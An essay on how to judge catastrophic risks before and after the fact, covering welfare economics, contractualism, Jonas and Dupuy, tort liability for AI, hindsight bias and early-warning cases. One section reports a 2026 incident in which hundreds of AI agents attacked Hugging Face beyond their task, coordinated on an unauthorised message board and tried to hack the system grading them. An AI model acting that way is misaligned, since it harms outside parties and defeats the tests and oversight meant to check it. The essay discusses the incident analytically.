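Anyone who prepares for both an early and a late danger will find afterwards that much of the work was for a case that never arose, but that does not make the plan a mistake. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy gives the example of an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black and the rest are white. Someone betting on the colour of the next ball should choose black, and that remains the right choice even if the ball turns out to be white.

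Dupuy thinks moral judgement is different. A man drives home drunk, brakes too late and skids across a pedestrian crossing. If he kills a child, other people and the law will judge him much more harshly than if the crossing is empty, although he drove in the same way. Philosophers call this moral luck. In an example from Bernard Williams, a painter modelled on Gauguin leaves his wife and children to work in Tahiti, and only his later success or failure can show whether he was justified. Dupuy believes humanity is in the painter's position with its technologies.

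The driver's case shows only that the outcome changes how much he has to answer for. He had the same reasons not to drive whatever the outcome. People deciding what to do about a dangerous technology don't yet know the outcome, just as the driver doesn't before he starts the car, so moral luck cannot help them choose.

Economists who evaluate a policy ex ante work out each person's prospects and then combine them. Those who evaluate it ex post judge each possible outcome as a whole and weight these judgements by probability. Both groups do this in advance and with the same information, so ex post evaluation is unrelated to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was.

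### A thousand people with the same risk

Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1 percent risk of death. If the risks are independent, like those of separate road accidents, about ten people will die. There is a 96 percent chance that between 4 and 16 will die, and practically no chance that everyone will. If the risk is fully shared, as it might be in a single underground shelter, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and a 1 percent chance that everybody does.

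Each person's risk is 1 percent in both situations, and the expected number of deaths is ten, so someone who looks only at individual prospects cannot tell the two apart. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, explain that this is true of every ex ante method and of some ex post methods, including the simplest, which adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome. They note that the best-known economic models of climate change add up welfare this way, and so give no extra weight to deaths that come all at once.

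Such deaths do not obviously deserve extra weight. The US president and vice president travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling thought that a family of four should fly together if they had to choose among four aircraft and knew that one was defective but not which. Each person has a one in four chance of dying either way. If they take separate planes, one of them will die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that they all survive and a one in four chance that they all die, leaving none of them to grieve.

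Rheinberger and Treich found that most surveys support Schelling's view. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67 percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20 percent thought the opposite. But most of these surveys asked about fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are poor evidence of what people think about disasters that could end a society. Sunstein compares 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, which has the same expected toll. He would address the one-in-a-million risk first because he thinks losing about two thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

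### Judging by each person's chances

The argument for judging a risk before its outcome is known starts from the ex ante Pareto principle. Under this principle, if one option gives every person higher expected welfare than any other option does, people should choose it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that anyone who accepts this principle and ranks policies by their expected value to society must measure that value as a weighted sum of individual welfare.

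A case with two people shows why. Write W(1,0) for the value of an outcome in which Ann lives and Bob dies, W(0,1) for the reverse, and so on. Tossing a coin to decide which of them lives gives each an even chance. So does tossing a coin to decide whether both live or both die. Neither person has a reason of self-interest to prefer one toss to the other, so society should value them equally:

½W(1,0) + ½W(0,1) = ½W(1,1) + ½W(0,0)

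Rearranging this gives

W(1,1) − W(0,1) = W(1,0) − W(0,0)

Saving Ann is therefore worth the same whether or not Bob lives. By the same reasoning, the thousandth death in a catastrophe is no worse than the first, at least if nobody outside the group is affected.

Harsanyi's sum also ignores how evenly people share the chances. In 1967 Peter Diamond imagined a prize that could go to Ann or Bob and would be worth the same to either. The total is the same whether Ann simply gets the prize or a coin toss decides, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. His objection doesn't affect the case of the 1,000 people, who all face the same risk, but it would count against putting every dangerous laboratory in one town to protect all the others.

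Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, objects that a policy can look harmless by this standard and still be certain to do harm. In his example, climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse. Suppose both regions are now at 5 units, and one will end up at 9 and the other at 1, with each equally likely to lose. Both regions can still expect 5 units, so nobody's prospects are worse. But the world is sure to become much more unequal, and someone who dislikes inequality knows this in advance.

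Another ex ante view comes from contractualism, a theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. It holds that an action is right if it can be justified to each person, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a large one. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) bases these complaints on people's prospects. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) discusses Frick's main example, a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second has a 99.9 percent chance of fully protecting each child but otherwise does not work, so about 1,000 will die. A third protects everyone except 1,000 children whose names are already known.

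If a healthy life is worth 10 units and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, a child can expect 9.99 units from the vaccine that fails at random, compared with 8 from the vaccine that paralyses. The random vaccine is the best choice for every child, so Frick thinks its use can be justified even to those who die. He would not use the vaccine that fails for 1,000 known children, because they could never have expected to gain from it. A contractualist who judged by outcomes would choose the vaccine that paralyses, because some children are practically certain to die with either of the others, and those children would have the strongest complaint.

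Rüger objects that Frick's answers depend too much on what people happen not to know. In one of his cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either kill the hostage whose box is made of ordinary glass or fire at the other 25, who will survive but be permanently disfigured, leaving each with 9.5 out of 10 units of well-being. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that she should be saved. If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage can then expect about 9.62 units if the villain fires the shot that kills and 9.52 if he fires the shots that disfigure, so Frick's view favours the killing. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make this difference.

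The case also shows that a person's prospects depend on how we describe that person. Zeta has a one in 26 chance of being in the weak box, but whoever is in it will certainly be shot. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle, as usually stated, is not fully defined.

Frick's approach gives surprisingly little weight to reducing the risk of extinction. If a measure lowered everyone's risk of death by one in a million, each person's claim would be only a millionth as strong as that of someone facing certain death, and the claims of eight billion people would not be added together. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, whose title refers to the Against Malaria Foundation, raises this doubt about work on existential risk.

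Contractualists cannot easily avoid the problem by judging a risk after its outcome is known. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) argues that they would then struggle to justify most public policy, because almost any road or medicine eventually kills someone. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen suggests a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

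### Judging by the possible outcomes

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) makes the most direct case against the ex ante Pareto principle. In its example, two boys, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable impairment, a condition valued at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other would give one boy full sight and leave the other with a severe impairment, valued at 0.65, with each boy equally likely to get full sight.

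Each boy can expect 0.825 from the gamble, so by the Pareto principle Teresa should choose it. But she cares most about whoever ends up worse off. If she knew which boy would lose, she would choose the equal medicine for his sake, whichever boy it was. She therefore knows what she would choose with full information, even though she does not know who would lose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that it would be irrational to choose anything else, and they call this the Principle of Full Information.

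A defender of the gamble might reply that the loser at least had a fair chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve let Teresa count that chance as part of the outcome, and she may choose the gamble if the chance matters enough to her. But she cannot justify the gamble just because both boys had better prospects. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve tentatively extend this conclusion to adults who want the gamble, because those adults also lack information and the medicine belongs to Teresa. Their argument is weaker when people want to take a risk with something of their own.

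The argument does not apply to a fully shared risk, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge. If a technology will either enrich everyone or kill everyone, someone who knew the outcome would go ahead in the first case and stop in the second, so people who don't know the outcome can't infer which to do. Most catastrophic risks are only partly shared, since a war or an engineered pandemic would probably kill some people and spare others.

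People may all support a gamble for incompatible reasons. Mongin (2017) calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it has no moral weight. For example, two rival countries might both prefer racing to build a new weapon over signing a treaty, because each is confident of winning. At most one of them can be right, so their agreement is no evidence that the race would be good for both. Such unanimity could be common with new technologies, because people disagree so much about the odds.

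### Why equality can favour a shared fate

Peter Hammond and John Broome tried to keep Harsanyi's sum by including the concern for equality in the measure of each person's welfare. Fleurbaey wanted a more explicit method. He required that nobody should prefer a policy that is sure to turn out worse, and that the evaluator should respect people's own attitudes to risk when everyone is certain to end up equally well off.

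From these requirements he derives a method with two steps. The evaluator first replaces each possible outcome with an equal level of welfare for everyone that would be just as good. The result is a gamble without inequality, in which everyone has the same prospects, so the evaluator can take the average of the equal levels, weighted by probability. With u₁ to uₙ for the welfare of n people, one common formula for the equal level is

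e = φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ))/n]

The function φ gives more weight to gains for people who have less, and φ⁻¹ converts the average of φ back into a level of welfare. If φ is the square root, the evaluator averages the square roots of everyone's welfare and squares the result. If a life counts as 1 and a death as 0, ten deaths among 1,000 people give an average of 0.99 and an equal level of 0.9801. That is as bad as losing the welfare of about 20 lives with the loss shared equally by everyone.

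The table applies this to three situations in which everyone has a 1 percent risk of death. The last column uses a different rule that squares the number of deaths, so each additional death counts as worse than the one before.

| Risk | Expected deaths | Loss by Fleurbaey's method | Average of deaths squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 10 | 19.9 | 110 |
| 2% chance that half die, chosen at random | 10 | 15 | 5,000 |
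| 1% chance that all die | 10 | 10 | 10,000 |

Under Fleurbaey's method, a given number of expected deaths is less bad when people are more likely to live or die together. The method even ranks a 1.9 percent chance of killing all 1,000 people in a group above an independent 1 percent risk of death for each, although the expected deaths are 19 rather than 10.

Squaring the number of deaths reverses the ranking but creates other problems. An evaluator would then choose to give each person an independent 1 percent risk of death over a 0.02 percent chance of losing everyone, although the first option is 50 times more dangerous for each person. The value of saving one life would also depend on how many others were dying, even from causes the policy could not affect.

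In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) found that spreading risks fairly can itself make mass death more likely. Suppose that two workers have to do a job that will cause one death on average. If one of them takes the whole risk, that worker will die and the other will survive. If each takes an independent 50 percent risk, which is fairer, there is a one in four chance that both die. When two people's risks are independent and have a fixed total, the chance that both die is greatest if the risks are equal.

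People seem willing to accept a somewhat higher chance of catastrophe in order to share risk equally. In a study that Rheinberger and Treich describe, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. All but one preferred giving every islander a 10 percent risk of death to giving half the islanders a 5 percent risk and the other half 15 percent, although the equal split made a very high death toll slightly more likely.

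In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out that Keeney's result assumes independent risks, which limits its relevance to real catastrophes. If the 1,000 people move from one large shelter into many small ones that fail independently, they are far less likely to all die at once, and each person's risk can stay at 1 percent. Planners can often make mass death less likely by separating things that might fail together, without treating anyone unfairly.

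Fleurbaey suspects that people give absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe only because they worry that it would prevent later generations from existing. His method assumes a fixed population, which excludes this worry. To count extinction as worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths, an evaluator has to include some loss beyond the lives of people already present, such as the people who would otherwise have been born.

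If the evaluator adds up deaths, any such loss makes the shared risk worse than the independent ones. With the square-root version of Fleurbaey's method, the shared risk is worse only if the extra loss is equivalent to at least 990 lives, almost as many as the catastrophe would kill. People who count all future generations will judge the loss to be far greater than that, so for them the choice of method matters very little. People who care only about those now alive would need another reason to treat extinction as special.

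### Jonas's rule for conflicting forecasts

These methods all need probabilities, and the philosopher Hans Jonas doubted that people could supply them for modern technology. In *Technology and Responsibility*, he recalled that the ancient Greeks saw their effects on nature as superficial, and so treated the earth and the sea as inexhaustible. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains that Jonas thought technology now had effects that people could not predict, and could threaten genuine human life. He therefore proposed a "heuristics of fear", under which people should listen to the forecasts that warn of catastrophe when forecasts differ.

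With two equally credible forecasts, the rule of acting on the worst one changes little, because the worse forecast already dominates the average, as it did with the two fire-insurance advisers. But if nine forecasters put the risk at 0.01 percent and one puts it at 1 percent, the average is 0.11 percent. The measure in the earlier cost-loss example was worth taking only if the risk was above 0.2 percent, so someone who acted on the worst forecast would take it, but someone who averaged all ten would not.

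Jonas's rule therefore gives a lot of power to whoever makes the most alarming forecast. Like other strong forms of precaution, it also doesn't help people decide what to do when the precaution could be just as dangerous as the risk it is meant to prevent.

His argument about how to treat the forecasters afterwards is stronger. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes him as writing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had turned out well. If people acted on the warning, it may have helped produce the good outcome.

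### Dupuy's fixed future

Dupuy thinks uncertainty is mostly an excuse for not acting, and that people fail to act because they cannot believe in a catastrophe even when they know it is coming. The philosopher Henri Bergson remembered that before Germany declared war on France in August 1914, war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. Successful prevention adds to the problem because, when the disaster never happens, people go on thinking it was impossible and the effort looks wasted.

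Most people picture the future as a tree with many branches, and prevention as avoiding the bad ones. Dupuy proposes "projected time", in which there is only one future, already fixed, and people look back from it to decide what to do now. A forecast must then account for how people will react to it, so that their reaction produces the future it describes. His best example is French economic planning, which tried to describe a future attractive and credible enough that people would bring it about.

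Dupuy recognises that a forecast of disaster has the opposite effect. If people believe it and prevent the disaster, the disaster was never the future. He compares this to a judge who kills people destined to commit crimes, so that the crimes never happen. His solution is to describe a catastrophe that people will prevent "barring an accident", which leaves a small probability, ε, that they will fail. This keeps the catastrophe in the future, so people fear it and avoid it with probability 1 − ε. Dupuy argues that this would no longer work if ε were zero.

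The repaired forecast can be true, but it no longer predicts a fixed catastrophe. Suppose the risk would be 40 percent if nobody worried about it, and that for each percentage point of risk people expect, their precautions lower the real risk by three points. If experts announced a risk of 40 percent, people's precautions would eliminate it and the forecast would be wrong. The only forecast that stays correct once people react to it is 10 percent, because 40 − 3 × 10 = 10. This 10 percent is Dupuy's ε, and people can calculate it and act on it while still thinking of the future as a tree of possible outcomes.

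Dupuy makes the stronger claim that the catastrophe really is part of the future. He compares the future to a quantum system in two states at once, one with the catastrophe and one without. But by the end of the century a nuclear war will either have happened or not, and if it has not, the war that people worked to prevent was only ever possible. Successful prevention also does not need a remaining chance of failure. The danger from a deadly virus is a good enough reason for a government to destroy the last stock of it, and doing so ends that danger.

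An ordinary conditional warning avoids the paradox. "Without precautions, disaster is likely" can be true even if people take precautions and no disaster follows. Dupuy describes such warnings but thinks they do not make a catastrophe believable. He may be right about that, and imagining a disaster as if it had already happened might help some people take it seriously. But he gives no evidence that it does, and people who were certain of a disaster would have little reason to try to prevent it.

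### How many lives a delay may cost

The choice of method can decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose a technology would save some patients in a population of 1,000, but launching it now carries a 2 percent risk of killing everyone. A year of safety work would lower the risk to 1 percent, but the patients would die during that year. The table shows how many deaths from the delay would be acceptable.

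| Method | Most patients' deaths that would justify the delay |
|---|---|
| Add up expected deaths | 10 |
| Fleurbaey's method, with square roots | 5 |
| Frick's contractualism, if the patients are already known | None |
| Frick's contractualism, if anyone could turn out to be a patient | 10 |
| Add up expected deaths, and count 9,000 future lives lost if everyone dies | 101 |

Fleurbaey's method permits fewer patient deaths than simple addition because the patients would die while others lived, whereas the catastrophe would affect everyone alike. On Frick's view, a known patient who loses a 98 percent chance of survival has a far stronger claim than anyone who gains one percentage point of safety. If nobody knows who the patients will be, the same delay can be in everyone's interest. Whether future lives count makes the largest difference, so people who disagree about acting early should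 first check whether they agree on that.

Jonas would probably favour the delay even if more patients died as a result, because their deaths would not threaten humanity's survival. Dupuy's proposal might persuade people to take the 2 percent risk seriously, but it gives no way to decide how many deaths from a delay would be acceptable.

### When nobody would survive to judge

Only people who survived a gamble on extinction could judge it afterwards. If 100 worlds each took a 10 percent risk of extinction, about 90 would survive, and people in all of them could say that the risk had been worth taking. If the risk were 50 percent, about 50 would survive, and people there could say the same. Their survival would therefore be poor evidence that taking the risk had been reasonable.

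The economists' kind of ex post evaluation is still possible, because living people carry it out beforehand. They can compare a world with people to an empty one and decide how much worse the empty one would be, although nobody would be there to regret it. Dupuy hopes that humanity will act in time so that its descendants never have to say "too late", but if there were no descendants, nobody could say it. If only a later verdict could show that a gamble was wrong, nobody could show that a gamble that killed everyone was wrong, so people have to judge it by what they can know before they take it.

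## Whether liability and blame after the event are enough

Courts usually judge a risk only after it has caused harm, but the prospect of a lawsuit can make people careful beforehand. A haulage firm that expects to pay for every crash has a reason to check its brakes. For catastrophic risks, this works only if the people taking the risk expect to be held responsible, and if jurors and voters can tell afterwards how large the risk was.

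### Shavell's four considerations

Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains how either rule can produce the right amount of care. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. Society does best when the firm minimises

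x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, a firm bears the cost of both its precautions and the harm it is expected to cause, so it chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. Under the negligence rule, it chooses the same level because proper care is cheaper than paying damages. But a firm that takes proper care pays nothing under this rule for the risk that remains, so it has no reason to do less of a dangerous activity.

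*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and safety rules. Liability has the advantage when firms know more about their risks than regulators do. Rules have the advantage when firms could not pay for the harm they cause, or might escape a lawsuit. The fourth consideration is administrative cost. Legal costs are at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive, but lawsuits arise only after harm occurs, whereas regulators also have to inspect firms that never hurt anyone.

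Two of the four considerations favour liability, because an AI developer knows more about its models than a regulator does and lawsuits over catastrophes would be rare. The other two count heavily against it. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and a $50 million precaution would cut the probability from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The precaution would save society $1 billion on average, but it would save the firm only $10 million in expected damages, because the firm cannot lose more than it has. The firm therefore has no financial reason to take the precaution.

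A firm may also escape a lawsuit, for example if nobody can trace a pathogen to its laboratory. If firms that cause harm pay only one time in four, courts can in theory correct this by awarding four times the damages. That does not help when the firm could not pay even the original amount, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

A tax equal to the expected harm would avoid the problem of firms being unable to pay for the harm they cause. In the example, the tax would be $2 billion, which the firm could afford, and taking the precaution would halve it. But the government would have to know the probability of harm in advance, and the main reason for preferring liability was that firms know more about the risks. Shavell concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and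 Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together, because regulators know too little about the risks and firms expect to pay less than the full harm.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make liability work even when nobody could pay for the worst outcome. If an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could have been far worse, the company responsible would pay compensation for that harm and punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

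Weil would also make AI developers strictly liable for systems that are hard to predict or control. Under negligence, victims must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, which is difficult when even the developers don't know how to make a system safe. Courts do not count a decision not to build the system as such a precaution.

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil imagines a system with a 0.01 percent chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001 percent chance of wiping out humanity. The expected toll is about 8,100 deaths, counting only people now alive. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that US agencies use, the expected loss is $81 billion. Weil believes current insurance policies tend to cap coverage at around $10 billion.

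If every launch of this kind led to a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit, punitive damages of $81 billion would cover the whole risk. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $810 billion, which no company could pay. A company able to pay $100 billion, with a one in ten chance of such a lawsuit, would expect to lose at most $10 billion, which equals the expected harm from a one in eight million chance of extinction. Damages under the proposal can therefore cover the full expected harm from very remote catastrophes, but not from the risks of several percent that many AI researchers expect. The proposal could still deter companies from larger risks, since few owners would accept a one in ten chance of losing everything.

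The proposal also depends on small accidents coming before large ones. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, which summarizes the proposal, Weil accepts that the threat of damages would not be enough if companies expected few warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore set the highest punitive damages where the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger danger.

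Liability also leaves a gap when companies compete. A company that pushes ahead may lead its rivals to hurry and take less care, but Weil, writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks making the first company pay for what the others do would be neither right nor practical.

Existing law is another obstacle. US courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to compensation, and no court has based them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislators are more likely than judges to change this. Legislators could also bar companies from training or launching a system until an insurer agrees to cover it, and require more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. This would help even without warning shots, but only up to the amount insurers could pay.

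Some legal scholars would use lawsuits only to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers put other people at risk, and doesn't require officials to know which precautions work. These are good reasons to keep liability alongside safety rules, but it is a poor replacement for them because companies can pay only a limited amount.

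Jurors would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been. Weil does not expect their estimates to be accurate, but thinks the system would work as long as they were not consistently too high or consistently too low. Research on hindsight suggests that jurors' estimates would be consistently off in one direction.

### How the outcome changes the verdict

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal. He asked them to estimate, from the account alone, how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, but those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still rated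 the reported outcome as more likely.

People also judge the quality of a decision by its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. Students rated the decision better when the man lived than when he died, although they had all the information the doctor had. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

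Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects legal judgements in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). In their scenario, a city could pay $100,000 to have someone watch a bridge, in case debris blocked the river and caused a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Paying was worthwhile under the simple cost-loss rule if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Among participants who decided before any flood, 24 percent wanted the city to pay. Among those who read the same evidence as jurors after a flood, 57 percent found the city negligent for not paying. A third group of participants, also acting as jurors, received instructions warning against hindsight, and 56 percent of them found the city negligent.

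The difference is large, and the warning hardly reduced it, though the participants were not real jurors. If real juries behave similarly, they will often find a firm liable when it made a reasonable choice and was unlucky. Firms that fear this might take more care against ordinary accidents than is worthwhile.

In Weil's cases, hindsight could bias jurors in either direction. They would know that a small accident had happened, which might make it seem predictable, and that the catastrophe had not, which might make it seem far-fetched. Weil wants them to estimate what the developer should have believed at the time. Written risk estimates from before the launch would help, but the law would have to require them, because companies otherwise have a reason not to record their worries.

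### Voters and near misses

Politicians face a similar problem. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US presidential election results with data on natural disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

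The findings concern disasters such as floods and storms, after which survivors can thank whoever sends help. The incentive to prepare is probably even weaker for a catastrophe that has never happened. When preparation succeeds, voters see only the expense, which is partly why people still argue about whether the work to fix the year 2000 computer problem was necessary.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that people often take near misses as reassurance, even though such events ought to help by revealing a danger without the full harm. Participants judged a manager who had skipped safety checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission went well, in another a fault destroyed the spacecraft, and in a third the same fault occurred but the spacecraft survived by luck. Participants rated the lucky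 manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose spacecraft was lost.

In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that people became more cautious when a near miss looked like a disaster that had almost happened, and less cautious when it looked like one they had avoided. Since the same event may fit both descriptions, the useful question is what would have had to change for it to end badly, and how likely that change was.

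### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to get past a test of their hacking ability. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), early reports put the number of attackers at one or two. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had attacked the company directly over six days. About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

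The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei thinks this makes it easy to dismiss, but that doing so would be a mistake. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei argues that more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. In 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

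A more optimistic reading is that this was the kind of recoverable error that Wildavsky thought societies should learn from. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since slowed its most advanced work while it strengthens its safeguards. People can accept this reading and still worry, because learning from one incident does not guarantee that the next will also be recoverable.

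The small amount of damage is weak evidence of safety, because it may mostly reflect the limits of the agents' abilities. Their behaviour is better evidence of what more capable agents might try. But Amodei's forecast depends on those agents being just as badly aligned, and we can't tell how likely that is from one incident, even one with 700 attackers, because the attackers were working together. The similar but less severe incidents that Amodei notes at other companies, including Anthropic, are therefore important, because they make it harder to explain the attack as one company's mistake.

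Ordinary compensation would cost OpenAI little, because the damage was small. Under Weil's proposal, a jury would also have to decide how much worse the attack could have been. If jurors thought the agents had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $200 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $200 million. At one in 100,000, it would be $2 million. Both sides could find experts to defend their figure, so the lawsuit would repeat the public disagreement and might not settle it.

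### Who has to prove what beforehand

If blame after the event is unreliable, someone has to decide earlier, on weaker evidence. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposes principles for US government agencies that have to make such decisions. The principles are meant to keep agencies from taking risky actions without considering how they could end in catastrophe, and from demanding impossibly definite proof before approving a precaution.

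Under these principles, an agency could not ignore a risk just because its probability fell below an arbitrary cut-off, though the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks as zero. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. At that figure, even a one in a million chance of extinction carries an expected loss of $600 million.

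The agency would also have to estimate probabilities when the evidence is poor, because doing nothing is also a risk. But multiplying a guess by an enormous loss can seem to justify almost anything, so the agency would have to explain in words why the danger was plausible. Phillips-Robins notes that a policy might well save ten lives, but an analysis that shows it saving billions probably contains a mistake. The agency would need reasons both for acting and for not acting, and could not assume in advance that either was right.

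A law that lets the government block a technology must assign the burden of proof. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

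There are good reasons to make it hard for officials to block models on weak evidence. Such a power is easy to abuse, and a mistaken block deprives users of something valuable. Officials may also block too readily if they expect blame for a disaster but none for lost benefits. Anthropic has faced sudden government action. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes export controls that shut down two of the company's most advanced models in the summer, after "a whirlwind series of phone calls" with officials. Separately, a court struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

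Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that under the draft the court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or to the independent evaluators who test the models, but would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The evaluators would need no licence and the companies could pay them, so they might compete to offer the least demanding tests. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security than the main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act.

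The word "imminent" is the biggest problem in the draft. Amodei's warning about the internet concerned a danger 6 to 12 months away, which a court might well not consider imminent. The government could then be unable to block a model based on a warning from Anthropic's own chief executive. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June the company had asked for a power to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", a standard that does not require the harm to be close.

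Strong proof and a high level of danger are separate requirements. If blocking a model would cost $1 billion and prevent a loss of $1 trillion, the cost-loss rule favours blocking it whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.1 percent. A court could demand convincing evidence that the chance is that high without demanding that the disaster be likely or imminent. A better law would keep court review but replace "imminent" with a test based on response time, so that the government could act once further delay would leave too little time for protection to work. It could also allow a short emergency block that ends unless a court extends it. The government could then stop a dangerous model before it had finished proving its case, and a mistaken block would be brief.

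## How early warnings and false alarms have turned out

A court deciding whether to block a technology might ask how often earlier warnings were right. The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Its editors picked 14 well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. People had treated all 14 as harmless until evidence of harm emerged.

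Most of the authors had taken part in the events they wrote about. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. They therefore had detailed knowledge, but also a stake in showing that the warnings deserved attention. For a second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the editors consulted scientific advisers and an academy of occupational and environmental health specialists. The editors added older cases, such as leaded petrol, and some that scientists still disputed, such as mobile phones.

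### Asbestos and leaded petrol

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry that, according to one asbestos worker, all nine of his colleagues in one workroom had died at around thirty. Nobody checked the worker's account. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931, after a study found the lung disease asbestosis in 66 percent of people who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Even then, officials had brought only two prosecutions by 1968, according to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, a century after Deane's report. According to *Too little too late*, historians broadly agree that even the 1931 rules came long after people understood the hazard.

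The diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, which made delay easy to defend. Whenever researchers found harm, someone could answer that factories had become less dusty since those workers were exposed, and nobody could test that claim for decades. Workers at one factory pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party as evidence of safety, but this left out the people the dust had killed.

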